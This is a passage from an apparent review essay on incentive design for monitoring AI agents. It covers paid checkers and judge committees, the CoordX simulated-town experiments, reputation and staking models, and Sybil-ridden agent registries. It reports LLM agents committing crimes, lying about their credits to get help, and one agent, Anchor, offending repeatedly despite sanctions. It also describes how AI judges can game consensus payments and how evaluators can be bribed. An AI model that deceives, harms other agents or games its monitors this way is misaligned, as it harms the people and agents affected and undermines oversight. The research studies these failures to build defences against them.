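If a check costs 0.1, C must exceed 1.5 when one post in five is bad and 11 when one in a hundred is bad.

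This arrangement can catch every accidental violation, but Alechina and colleagues prove that it cannot catch every deliberate one. If checkers caught every deliberate violation, no agent would choose to break the rules. Agents would then earn no rewards for checking, so they would stop checking, and breaking the rules would become worthwhile again.

The proposed solution is to tolerate a few violations, which the forum has to do because the checkers depend on them for income. Suppose a forbidden post is worth 2 to its author and a permitted one is worth 1. If the forum has half of all posts checked, and chooses which ones only after they are submitted, a forbidden post is also worth 1 on average. The designer then chooses a tolerable rate of violations, say 1%, and sets the reward at 100 tokens. The forum checks more often if the rate rises above 1% and less often if it falls below.

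If rewards are large, two accomplices might arrange for one to post something that breaks the rules and the other to find it and collect the reward. Choosing both the checker and the payer at random removes the profit, because the accomplices are as likely to pay the reward as to receive it.

The scheme also assumes that a checker who finds a violation can prove it to anyone almost instantly, as with contradictory signatures on Ethereum. A false accusation then earns nothing, and nobody has to supervise the checkers.

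### Paying judges to agree

*Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) considers communities such as Wikipedia, where members may honestly disagree about whether a contribution is acceptable. In the paper's scheme, a randomly chosen committee of judges votes on every contribution, and each judge's payment depends on whether the judge's vote agrees with the others. The table gives the payments in tokens if one contribution in five is bad.

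| | Committee accepts | Committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge votes to accept | 0 | −1 |
| Judge votes to reject | −1 | about +4 |

Judges cannot profit by voting without examining the case. A judge that always votes to accept loses 1 unit in a fifth of cases, or 0.2 on average. A judge that always votes to reject gains 4 units in a fifth of cases and loses 1 in the rest, which averages about zero, or slightly less under the exact formula. A careful judge that rarely errs earns about 0.8 on average.

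If each judge errs one time in ten and their errors are independent, a committee of ten will accept a bad contribution about 1.5 times in 10,000. It will reject a good one about 16 times in 10,000, because a tie counts as a rejection. A wrongful rejection is expensive for the author, who pays every judge that voted with the majority and would owe about 40 tokens if all ten voted to reject.

Having ten judges assess every contribution is a lot of work, so Alechina and colleagues suggest starting with five and calling five more only if fewer than four of them agree. The first five settle more than nine cases in ten, so the average number of judges is below 5.5.

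*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for checking the reasoning of AI systems. Programs, language models and human experts each examine small pieces of the reasoning. They submit encrypted votes before anyone can see how the others voted. Experts must deposit a stake, and a vote counts as correct if it agrees with the consensus.

In their example, a correct vote earns 6. An incorrect one costs 8 if the network slashes the expert's stake, which happens with a probability of 0.2 to 0.5, depending on reputation. An honest expert who errs 30% of the time and has the worst possible reputation earns

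0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3.0

per item on average. A malicious one that always votes against the consensus loses 0.5 × 8 = 4.0. Huang and colleagues prove that, under such conditions, honest experts will almost certainly make a profit over time and malicious ones a loss.

These figures assume that the consensus is normally right. When it is wrong about an item, an expert who sees the mistake expects to lose between 1.6 and 4.0, while each expert who makes it earns 6. Secret voting stops experts from copying one another, but they can still make the same error. Judges that run on the same language model could share its errors, like witnesses with the same faulty sensor, and the payments would then punish the only judge that disagreed.

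An expert can also guess what the consensus will be. If 90% of items pass, an expert who approves everything unread agrees with the majority that often and earns 5.0 per item, even with the worst reputation, compared with 3.0 for honest work in the example. The Wikipedia scheme avoids this by paying nothing for agreement that a contribution is acceptable. Huang and colleagues also plan to use honeypots, test items whose answers the organisers already know, so that some payments do not depend on the majority.

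Even under the Wikipedia scheme, all the judges could settle on the same lazy answer. Alechina and colleagues acknowledge that if everyone else always votes to accept, no judge can gain by voting differently. They expect this not to happen in practice because most members want the community's standards upheld. That is plausible for people who edit an encyclopedia together, but much less plausible for agents instructed to maximise their own utility.

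### Paying auditors who find nothing

Rewards for detected violations can also undermine professional auditors. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a government that wants auditors to check AI companies but cannot tell good auditors from bad ones. In the model, a good auditor spends 1 unit more per company on tools and staff and detects unsafe work 60% of the time, while a bad auditor detects none. Companies can see which kind they have before they decide whether to work safely.

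Suppose the government pays auditors a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company they catch. Where good auditors would deter companies, a company with a good auditor works safely, so the auditor finds nothing and loses the 1 it invested. A bad auditor also finds nothing, but it has invested nothing. Auditors therefore learn not to invest, and companies learn that they can be unsafe. In this model, the auditors stay in the market anyway and give a false impression of safety.

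A larger bounty does not help, because a good auditor still has no one to catch. The forum has the same problem, since successful monitoring removes the income that pays for it. Alechina and colleagues keep some deliberate violations going so that checkers have something to find, but that would be a poor solution if the violation were unsafe work on a powerful AI system.

Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor 1.2 per company and taking the money back from those that miss unsafe work. A good auditor then keeps 0.2 after its costs, while a bad one keeps nothing. In their simulations, many auditors became good where the danger was high enough to justify it, but some did not, because auditors grow complacent when companies behave well. Much larger payments produced more good auditors but also slowed companies down where the risks were low.

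The government can take the money back only if it learns what an auditor missed, for example by monitoring accidents. The model assumes it always does. If it discovered a missed case with probability d, a bad auditor would expect to keep 1.2(1 − d), so good auditing would pay better only if d exceeded 5/6. More generally, a payment of g requires d > 1/g. A payment of 4 would therefore work even if the government discovered just over a quarter of missed cases, but it would have to pay 4 for every company whose auditor found nothing wrong.

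## A simulated town with and without a signed record of every action

A signed record of every action by agents would make it easier to find out what Bova et al.'s auditors missed, because nobody could deny an act in the record. *Guardrails Between Agents*, by David Hyland-Wood, Peter Robinson and Rob Ewin, is the most direct test so far of how AI agents behave when proof is almost certain. Its four studies consist of 79 runs of a simulated town where software either blocks crimes in advance or helps to punish them afterwards.

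Hyland-Wood and Ewin designed CoordX, the protocol that keeps the record, and all three designed the rule system that runs on it, so they have an interest in its success. To limit the effect of that interest, they registered their hypotheses and methods before the main runs of each study, reported every run, and published the code and data.

### Ten agents and four crimes

The town is a smaller copy of an earlier one. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) let ten agents live in a simulated town for 15 days and compared several language models. The rules prohibited violence, theft and arson, but nobody enforced them. When all ten agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, they committed none of these crimes and all survived. When they ran on Grok 4.1 Fast, they attacked and robbed one another, and all died within four days. Hyland-Wood and colleagues infer from the logs that the agents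 died because they ran out of energy, not because of the violence.

The original software is not public, so Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town from the published prompts, character profiles and logs. They used a later Grok model for all ten agents because Grok's town had turned out worst.

An agent takes one turn per game hour and has 39 tools for moving, talking, working, voting and so on. Four of the tools are for committing crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing and setting fire to a building. Agents constantly lose energy and buy more with credits, which they earn by working. They also have a score called Influence. From the second study on, a punch or an intimidation added 80 points of Influence, which affected an agent's pay, and a thief could take up to 40 credits. The researchers designed the town to have a crime problem by choosing the lowest of three reward levels that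 produced at least ten crimes a day in trial runs.

They compared five main versions of the town.

| Version | What happens to a crime |
|---|---|
| No enforcement | It goes ahead and has no official consequences |
| Signed record only | It goes ahead, and the record contains a signed entry for it |
| Witness proof | A victim or witness can report it, and a true report sometimes succeeds |
| Record proof | A victim or witness can report it, and a true report always succeeds |
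| Refusal | The software rejects it before it takes effect |

With witness proof, a report's chance of success came from police statistics for the Australian state of New South Wales: 48.6% for intimidation, 30% for a punch, 21.1% for theft and 6.5% for arson. A successful report led to an immediate sanction, which was 210 Influence for intimidation, the most common crime. A report had to match a real crime to succeed, so the first three studies test the effect of changing p, a violator's chance of being sanctioned, while q, an innocent agent's chance, stays at zero.

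### How the software refuses a crime

*CoordX Types* (Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson, 2026) describes a type as a short document that sets the rules for what the entries in a record mean and which of them count. Each party checks every entry against the type on its own computer. A fingerprint identifies the exact text of the type, so nobody can quietly change the rules after others have agreed to them.

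A rule may depend only on the entry being checked, the earlier entries it follows from, and any others it cites. Parties that hold the same entries therefore reach the same verdict, and nothing that arrives later can change it. In the town, the type rejects any entry that calls a crime tool, which makes the violation impossible, as Ng and Shen's mediator does.

Refusal works well against an act that is wrong in itself, such as a punch, but less well against acts that are wrong only in combination. A rule cannot compare two entries that branch off from the same point, so if they conflict, the software may admit both and can only flag the conflict afterwards. PeerReview's storage server could therefore still promise its clients more space than it had.

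### What signing and refusing achieved

The first study ran each version three times for three game days. Without enforcement, agents committed an average of 12.3 crimes per run (range 0 to 33). With the signed record alone, they averaged 8.7 (range 3 to 20). The ranges overlap so much that the difference is weak evidence of an effect. Signing made every crime provable, but nobody used the proof, so the sanction in the deterrence condition was still zero.

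Refusal reduced crimes to zero in all three runs, although agents attempted 87. One of these towns still collapsed when most of its agents ran out of energy. Agents in this study often earned credits and then failed to spend them on energy, a problem the researchers corrected before the second study.

They also tested types that permitted a limited number of each crime, with limits based on Australian crime rates and a game day treated as a year. No run exceeded its limits, but in one run agents used up their allowance of intimidation and switched to punching. A rule that blocks only the most common offence may therefore push agents towards another.

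### Certain proof and few reports

The second study added sanctions, but agents could report a crime only at the police station, and few victims went there. The third study let agents report from anywhere. The table shows totals for five runs of each version. Runs lasted three game days in the second study and two in the third. The table lists the crimes of one agent, Anchor, separately from those of the other nine.

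| Study and version | Crimes | Crimes per game day | By Anchor | By the others | Reports | Successful reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no enforcement | 191 | 12.7 | 152 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Study 2, witness proof | 267 | 17.8 | 249 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Study 2, record proof | 260 | 17.3 | 251 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Study 2, refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Study 3, witness proof | 154 | 15.4 | 126 | 28 | 50 | 21 |
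| Study 3, record proof | 118 | 11.8 | 107 | 11 | 39 | 36 |

In the second study, both versions with sanctions had more crime than the version without, because one agent, Anchor, committed far more crimes when sanctions were possible. The other nine agents committed fewer.

In the third study, 92% of reports succeeded with the signed record and 42% with witnesses. The researchers built this gap into the experiment by setting both success rates in advance. The three reports that failed with the signed record did not match any crime. The agents' response is more informative. They committed 23% fewer crimes when proof came from the record than when it came from witnesses.

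Hyland-Wood and colleagues attribute the reduction to agents other than the main offender, Anchor. Their totals only partly support this. Anchor's crimes fell by 19 and the other agents' by 17, so Anchor accounts for slightly more than half of the reduction. But the other agents' crimes fell by 61%, and Anchor's by only 15%.

The whole reduction could also be due to chance. In the second study, the number of crimes in runs with record proof ranged from 2 to 123 under identical rules. When the researchers compared runs in pairs, the runs with record proof had fewer crimes in three of five pairs in the second study and four of five in the third. If the kind of proof made no difference, record proof would still have fewer crimes in at least three of five pairs half the time, and in at least four of five about 19% of the time.

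The third study had no version without enforcement. With record proof, it had 11.8 crimes a day, only slightly fewer than the 12.7 a day without enforcement in the second study. The experiments therefore provide some evidence that certain proof deters better than uncertain proof, but hardly any that it reduced total crime below the level without enforcement.

Even if the reduction is real, the proof itself may not have caused it. Agents with the signed record were told that "a reported crime is always proven", while agents with witnesses were told only that it might be. An agent could have responded to that sentence without ever seeing a report succeed. The researchers suggest separating the effect of the proof from that of the announcement by pairing each kind of proof with the other kind's announcement, although one of these combinations would give agents a false promise.

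### How many crimes agents would have to report

Certain proof helps only after somebody reports the crime. In the third study, agents filed about one report for every three crimes. Hyland-Wood and colleagues use this rate to estimate whether intimidation paid. Let r be the share of crimes that agents report and c the chance that a true report succeeds. A crime gains 80 Influence and a successful report costs 210, so an offender expects to lose

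r × c × 210.

With the signed record, this is 0.33 × 1 × 210, or about 69. With witnesses, it is 0.33 × 0.486 × 210, or about 34. Both are less than 80, so intimidation still brought a net gain.

Setting the expected loss equal to the gain shows how many crimes agents would have to report.

| Proof | Chance that a true report succeeds | Expected penalty at a report rate of 33% | Report rate needed to deter |
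|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record | 100% | 69 | 38% |
| Witnesses | 48.6% | 34 | 78% |

The signed record thus came close to making intimidation unprofitable. A slightly higher report rate would have been enough, as would raising the sanction from 210 to 243. With witnesses instead, the sanction would have had to rise to about 500. Better proof lets an organiser deter the same violation with fewer reports or a milder sanction.

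The calculation assumes that agents care about Influence, which is doubtful. The second study included extra runs in which Influence had no benefits. Without these benefits, crime was lower in three of the six comparisons and higher in the other three. If agents didn't care about gaining Influence, they probably didn't mind losing it either.

### The agent that kept offending

Anchor committed 86% of the crimes in the third study and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. After 49 of the sanctions, the same agent committed another crime, with a median delay of one game hour, or one turn. Seven of the other eight sanctions came in the last two hours of a run, when little time was left to reoffend.

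These figures rule out a strong deterrent effect but not a weak one. Anchor committed about one crime every two game hours, so it would usually have offended again soon even if each sanction had made it slightly more cautious. Comparing its crime rate just before and just after sanctions would be a better test.

Anchor's official role was conflict mediator, but its profile included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" and listed physical confrontations among its methods. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more conflict rather than as a penalty. If an agent welcomes a sanction, S is negative in the deterrence condition, and better proof encourages the violation. This could explain why Anchor committed more crimes with sanctions than without them in the second study, but the difference could also be due to chance.

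Anchor's profile, with its instruction to create conflict, seems to lead to violence with some models and not with others. Akkil and colleagues used the same ten profiles with other models. When Claude played every character, including Anchor, nobody committed any of the prohibited crimes. In a town with several models, Gemini played Anchor and committed only three of the 237 crimes. The CoordX studies tested one model and, in effect, one offender, so they don't show how a population with many occasional offenders would respond to sanctions.

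An agent's behaviour may also depend on its neighbours. Akkil and colleagues report that 4.6% of Grok agents' actions were violations when they lived only with each other, compared with 0.4% in the mixed town. They suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained the Grok agents. But only three agents in the mixed town ran on Grok, and Anchor was not one of them, so part of the drop may reflect which characters Grok played.

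Other experiments have had more success with sanctions. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite *Law in Silico*, a simulation in which agents making single decisions committed less crime when they perceived punishments as harsher. They also cite a repeated donation game in which agents running on one model were better able to keep cooperating when they could give up some of their own payoff to punish others. Neither experiment involved an agent as committed to conflict as Anchor.

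### The risk of filing a report

Offenders attacked agents that had reported crimes, which Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe as retribution. The second study had 28 such attacks with witness proof and 33 with record proof, 25 of them in a single run. The third study had 15 with witness proof and 17 with record proof.

The totals do not show that the attacks on reporters were retaliation. These attacks made up between 10% and 14% of crimes in each version. If Anchor had chosen victims at random from the other nine agents, each would have suffered 11% of Anchor's crimes. Reporters were often victims already, and an agent that repeatedly attacks the same neighbours will hit some that have reported it. Showing retaliation would require evidence that an agent suffered more attacks after filing a report than before.

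Even without the risk of revenge, a victim in this town had little reason to report. The offender usually offended again within an hour, and any benefit from a sanction went to everyone, a problem known as second-order free-riding. Ye and Steinhardt hid reporters' names from the accused agents. Hiding names is harder in a shared record where every action carries its author's signature, unless the designers keep the reports confidential. In the American vehicle system, an authority shuffles reports to protect the drivers who send them.

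Refusal avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone reporting a crime.

### When the keeper of the record cheats

In the first three studies, one honest program checked every action, kept the only log and judged the reports. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary central log could have provided equally certain proof in those studies. For the fourth study, they divided the ten agents among three organisations, with three agents each in A and B and four, including Anchor, in C. The software was supposed to refuse every crime, and agents could report any that got through.

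C hosted the platform in two versions of the town. In one, it ran the platform honestly. In the other, it let its own agents commit crimes, deleted those crimes from the log, and had its agents file a false report against an agent of A or B every four game hours. The researchers programmed this cheating, so the AI agents did not choose it.

In the other two versions, each organisation checked every entry itself. An action took effect only if both organisations other than the author's accepted it. A report succeeded only if both organisations other than the accused's found the signed entry for the crime. C therefore had no say over its own agents' actions, and it could not convict an agent of A without B's agreement.

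| Who checks the actions | Crimes committed | Crimes refused | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, honestly | 0 | 69 | None filed |
| C, while cheating | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
| All three organisations, honestly | 0 | 88 | None filed |
| All three organisations, while C tries to cheat | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

Anchor committed all 71 crimes under the cheating host, 39 of them against agents of its own organisation. Agents filed 42 genuine complaints, including 15 from C's own agents, and the host upheld none. So violators from C faced no risk of being sanctioned, while innocent agents of A and B received 55 sanctions.

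An honest host did just as well as the shared record, so the record's advantage is that no one has to know whether the host is honest. These results were expected from the design. They confirm that the software followed its rules, but they don't show anything new about how AI agents behave.

The rules also have weaknesses that this study did not test. Every other organisation has to accept an action, so a dishonest one could paralyse its rivals by refusing everything they do. It could also protect an accomplice in another organisation by denying that it had found the entry for a crime. Two organisations that lied together could uphold a false report against the third, but they could not produce the third organisation's signature for an outsider to check, just as nobody can frame an Ethereum validator without its key. In the study, only C was dishonest, it treated the other organisations'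 actions fairly, and no agent could attack the protocol itself.

Simpler arrangements might stop some of the same cheating. The central host kept a private log without CoordX's signatures. If it had to give every agent a signed receipt for each action and let other organisations hold checkpoints of the log, deleting records of crimes unnoticed would be much harder. The host could still let crimes happen, but the other organisations would have evidence against it.

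### How the agents reacted to a dishonest host

The design did not determine how the agents would respond to the cheating. Hyland-Wood and colleagues expected the agents of A and B either to stop filing reports that achieved nothing or to strike back at C's agents, but the agents did neither. Their complaints rose from three on the first day to 24 on the second, while crimes against them rose from 11 to 21. They tried to commit five crimes against C's agents under the cheating host and six under the honest one. Nobody proposed expelling an agent of C, although the agents could have put this to a vote.

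The researchers conclude that current agents can't be relied on to notice or correct a dishonest host. But the agents' instructions still said that the software refused crimes and that the record would prove any reported crime. Agents that trusted these instructions would keep reporting, however often their reports failed. The runs also lasted only two game days, so the agents had little time to work out that the instructions were false and organise a vote.

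### Harms that a rule cannot recognise

Software can block a punch because the tool used identifies the act, but it can't block a lie sent through the ordinary messaging tool. In Akkil and colleagues' town, the Claude agents committed no crimes with the prohibited tools, but they had the most confirmed deceptions of any population. In 18 cases, an agent asked for help by claiming it had no credits left when the ledger showed that it had some.

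The researchers needed the ledger to confirm deception. An AI classifier flagged 81 possible deceptions across all the towns, and the researchers checked each against the town's records. They confirmed 39, rejected 14 and could not verify 17. The other 11 were part of experiments that the agents had announced. In some of the rejected cases, the classifier had flagged a truthful report of a theft or a fire as a lie. A platform that punished false reports based on the classifier alone would have punished agents for telling the truth.

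Refusal can also stop useful actions. The town's rules removed four of 39 tools, all four chosen because they were crimes, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure what honest agents lost. They cite CaMeL, a system that limits what an agent can do with untrusted data. It solved 77% of the tasks in a benchmark, while an agent without such limits solved 84%. They recommend refusal for acts that must never happen. For acts that software can't refuse in advance, they recommend sanctions, which work only if agents respond to them.

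### Teaching agents to learn from sanctions

In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) propose building AI agents that respond to sanctions, an ability they call normative competence. A competent agent notices a sanction, works out which of its actions caused it, and adjusts its behaviour. It can also predict how a community would judge an action it has not yet tried, and knows where to ask if it is unsure.

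They consider an agent competent if, on average across the communities it might enter, it achieves nearly as much as an agent that already knows the rules. It cannot fully match the informed agent if it can learn a rule only by breaking it and being punished. They therefore propose new institutions in which democratically selected people would decide what is acceptable and answer agents' questions while the agents work. Agents would be expected to help enforce the answers, for example by refusing to do business with a firm that ignores court orders.

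Anchor failed even though it could understand a sanction. The agents' instructions explained the rules, and Anchor's reasoning shows that it understood what a report was. But it was pursuing conflict, and a sanction did not hinder that. Hadfield and colleagues assume that agents have goals which punishment sets back, and recognise that agents need motivation as well as competence. CARP's merchants had the opposite problem. They wanted sales, but most needed a note to connect their losses with a change to their listing.

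In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can make this connection themselves. A newcomer answered difficult exam questions and could improve its answers by discussing them with two other agents. Those two shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with a made-up word. Otherwise they replied "No response." The rules were arbitrary so that no model could know them from its training.

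A newcomer that remembered its last ten discussions hardly ever learned the rule, even when a leading model wrote its messages. It did better with an added component that studied the other agents' messages and edited the newcomer's to match, but the results varied widely with the rule and the model. When the other agents also had meaningless habits, newcomers copied those along with the rule, and kept doing so even when Wynn and colleagues penalised them for it. The newcomers were good at imitation but could not tell which behaviour the group enforced.

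Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found a similar lack of adjustment in a ten-round public goods game with models from the Qwen 2.5 family. People usually contribute less as the game goes on, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. The models also did not reduce their contributions in the final round, even though the instructions had announced it. Teo concludes that they choose a strategy based on the type of game and do not revise it as they see what others do. These are older and mostly small models, so newer ones may learn more from experience.

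Giving agents something to lose could make sanctions more effective, but it also carries risks. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents don't value money or freedom by default, so it is unclear how fines or confinement would deter them. An agent designed to value its own money could conflict with the person it works for, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) also expresses doubt that sanctions will deter agents whose motives differ from those of people. Disapproval might work as a milder sanction, since language models learn from human writing, but according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), nobody knows whether criticism from other agents changes an AI agent's later conduct.

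An agent that is very good at predicting sanctions may also learn when it can safely break a rule. Hadfield and colleagues therefore distinguish competence from compliance, which means keeping to a community's rules even when nobody is likely to punish a violation. They would measure compliance by counting an agent's punishable acts, including those that went unpunished. This count requires evidence of unreported violations, which a signed record can supply. In the third CoordX study, 82 of the 118 crimes with proof in the record never led to a sanction.

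## Agents that can discard their identity, and owners who answer for them

A signed record can prove which account broke a rule, but the proof is of little use if the account's controller can open another. The town in the CoordX studies had a fixed population of ten, so nobody there could escape a bad record by returning under a new name, which is called whitewashing. On the open internet, one person can create thousands of software agents, and in many systems getting a new name takes almost no money or effort.

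### Why newcomers pay for other people's misconduct

Whitewashing harms honest newcomers too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999; published in the *Journal of Economics and Management Strategy* in 2001) calculates the minimum size of this harm. In its model, players are paired at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 1 each, and two who defect get nothing. If only one defects, that player gets 2 and the other loses 1. In each round, some players leave and new ones replace them. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but not who is behind it.

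When names are permanent, players can deter cheating by defecting against anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. But a player who can change names freely can cheat, gain 1 and return in the next round as a newcomer. Veterans can prevent this by sometimes defecting against newcomers, who must cooperate anyway, an arrangement Friedman and Resnick call "paying dues". If a tenth of the players leave each round, veterans have to exploit newcomers in about 58% of their meetings to make changing names unprofitable. This lowers the average payoff from 1 to about 0.95 per round.

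People on the early internet had already imposed such dues on newcomers. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send a card first and hope to get one in return. Some sellers on eBay waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear before shipping, but shipped to established buyers at once.

Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population with occasional mistakes, no stable set of strategies does noticeably better than dues. For example, under a more lenient rule, agents would trust newcomers unless somebody cheated in the previous round. But in a large group somebody makes a mistake in almost every round, so newcomers would nearly always be distrusted.

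An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats would shut out poor newcomers. If cheats instead forfeit a deposit, an authority has to decide who has cheated. Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person a single, irreplaceable pseudonym in each community. An intermediary checks the person's real identity and signs the pseudonym without seeing it. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the letter inside. The intermediary then knows that the person has a pseudonym, but not which one.

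For AI agents, the intermediary would have to issue one pseudonym per owner, because an owner can create any number of agents. An owner could still get more pseudonyms by borrowing other people's identities.

### When a good name is worth more spent than kept

Friedman and Resnick's players have the same amount at risk in every meeting. In a market, an agent with a good reputation attracts more customers and bigger jobs, so it also has more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either keep working honestly or take its customers' money and start again.

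Reputation has two parts in their model. Its level F is how well customers rate the agent, and its maturity M is how much evidence supports the rating. Both run from 0 to 1. In their numerical examples, the business customers entrust to the agent is proportional to √(FM), so an agent with a perfect rating but a maturity of only 0.04 gets a fifth of the business it would get with a maturity of 1.

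Let v be the business entrusted to the agent in each period, f the share it keeps as a fee, and θ the share it can steal. Starting again costs K, and W is the present value of the business it will get under its new name. The discount factor β is what a dollar in the next period is worth now, and it is closer to 1 if customers arrive more often. In the simplest version of the model, reputation changes so slowly that an honest agent's business stays constant. Honesty then pays when

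fv/(1 − β) ≥ θv − K + W.

The table applies this to Gatta and colleagues' baseline figures, converted into dollars. An agent with a perfect reputation gets $1,000 of business per period, and one with a new identity gets $10. The fee is 6%, a cheat can take 70%, and starting again costs $50. The discount factor is 0.9 unless the row gives another value.

| Agent | Business per period | Value of honesty | Value of cheating | Better choice |
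|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | $800 | $480 | $515 | Cheating |
| Newer | $200 | $120 | $95 | Honesty |
| Newer, starting again is free | $200 | $120 | $203 | Cheating |
| Established, starting again costs $100 | $800 | $480 | $465 | Honesty |
| Established, discount factor of 0.95 | $800 | $960 | $521 | Honesty |
| Established, stake of 10% | $800 | $456 | $435 | Honesty |

In the top row, the agent earns $48 per period, which is worth $480 in total. If it cheats, it takes $560, pays $50 and earns about $5 under its new name. The newer agent stays honest because the $50 is large compared with what it could steal.

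With these figures, each extra dollar of business adds 60 cents to the value of honesty and 70 cents to the value of cheating. The temptation to cheat therefore grows with reputation, and an agent with more than about $446 of business per period does better by cheating. Customers who choose the agent with the best record would be choosing the one with the strongest incentive to cheat them. If the discount factor is 0.95, an extra dollar adds $1.20 to the value of honesty, and a good reputation deters cheating, as people usually expect.

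A cheating agent does not always need a new name, since it may keep most of its record and customers if a theft leads to only a few bad reviews. In Gatta and colleagues' simulations, cheating was generally worthwhile in more situations when the agent could keep its name than when it had to start again. Whitewashing, in which a cheat abandons its name for a new one, is therefore not the worst outcome for a market, because the cheat at least loses its record.

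The model assumes that honest agents never lose their reputation by mistake. Suppose that false reports gave the established agent a 1% chance per period of losing its business for good. If starting again cost $100, honesty would be worth about $440 instead of $480, which is less than the $465 from cheating. False positives therefore weaken reputation as an incentive to be honest, in the same way that they weaken a fine.

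### What a stake adds and what it costs

The model does not let agents leave for good, so it overstates how well the cost of a new identity deters cheating. An agent that has just taken $560 has no reason to pay $50 for an identity that will earn it about $5. If agents can cheat and leave, even the newer agent gains by cheating, because it takes $140 and staying honest is worth only $120.

A stake works against such an agent because the agent hands over the money before it has a chance to cheat. Let s be the stake as a share of the agent's business, and a the cost per period of locking up a dollar. The condition becomes

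(f − as)v/(1 − β) ≥ (θ − s)v − K + W.

If locking up money costs 3% per period, the 10% stake in the table's last row is enough to make honesty worthwhile for the established agent. Deterring agents that never intend to return requires a stake of about a seventh of their business.

An honest agent pays to keep its stake locked up in every period, while a cheat loses the stake only once. If the discount factor is 0.975 and locking up money costs 5% per period, a $100 stake costs the honest agent $5 per period, or $200 in total after discounting, compared with the $100 a cheat loses. A larger stake then reduces the advantage of honesty. Gatta and colleagues prove that, when reputation changes very slowly, a larger stake never makes an honest agent cheat as long as its fees exceed the cost of its stake. They leave open what happens when honest work would make a loss.

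A larger stake can also make honest agents do worse work. The reward for good work is future business, which is less profitable if the agent has to lock up more money to get it. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. A platform can reduce the burden by paying interest on the stake, much as Ethereum pays its validators.

### Registries that anyone can fill

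Gatta and colleagues consider ERC-8004, a proposed standard for AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, with registries for identity, reputation and validation. The identity registry gives each agent a token that points to a file describing its services. Clients record ratings in the reputation registry. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as repeating the work or using cryptographic proof.

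For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in January and February 2026 to 13 May. The validation registry was not yet running on any of them. The researchers also looked for Sybil reviewers, which are accounts that seem to belong to one party posing as many.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
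|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

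Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registrations, or 7%, had both a valid file and a service to offer. More than half of the Ethereum registrations did not point to a file. Nearly half of the Ethereum registrations came in batches of up to 182 agents. These batches are not necessarily fraudulent, since some platforms register agents for their users. One account on Base received 6,975 identities and passed on 6,909 to different addresses.

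The ratings are harder to explain innocently. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers submitted an average of 387 ratings each, many with labels that look machine-generated. Some of the flagged reviewers may be genuine, because a flag for coordinated behaviour does not prove that one party controlled the accounts. Even if many are, a buyer cannot easily tell which ones.

The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can rate them from another address. A hundred ratings cost 27 cents at the median price on Base. Gatta and colleagues leave such manipulation out of their model, in which a new agent has to build up maturity gradually. If an owner can buy a long record for less than a dollar, starting again is nearly free, as in the table's third row. The token is also transferable, so a cheat might buy an established agent and exploit its reputation.

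Owners can also use the registry to lower rivals' average ratings. It accepts almost any number as a rating and doesn't fix a scale, so ratings out of 5 and out of 100 appear alongside revenues in dollars. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. The standard warns against averaging everyone's ratings and leaves buyers to decide which reviewers to count. But according to Xiong and colleagues, the services that were supposed to rate the reviewers don't exist yet.

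A rating can include proof that the reviewer paid for something, but *AgentValve* (2026) cites a finding that more than 98% of ratings have neither such proof nor a link to a task. Requiring proof of payment would have limited effect, because an owner could buy from its own agent through another account and get most of the money back. *AgentValve* instead limits how much a buyer can lose, based on how much trust honest agents have extended to the seller's part of the network. Fake accounts that an owner adds around its agent do not increase that trust.

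### Escrow and signed approvals

Escrow reduces what a cheat can take. Under ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026, a client deposits the payment, an agent submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether to pay the agent or refund the client. If escrow limited the share that the established agent could steal to 50% instead of 70%, cheating would be worth about $355 instead of $515, which is less than the $480 from honesty.

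The evaluator then becomes the weak point. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes how a seller could bribe the evaluator or secretly be the evaluator. Because identities are easy to create for evaluators as well as sellers, an attacker could also create so many evaluators that the system is likely to pick one of them. An attacker could also replace the chosen evaluator just before the assignment takes effect.

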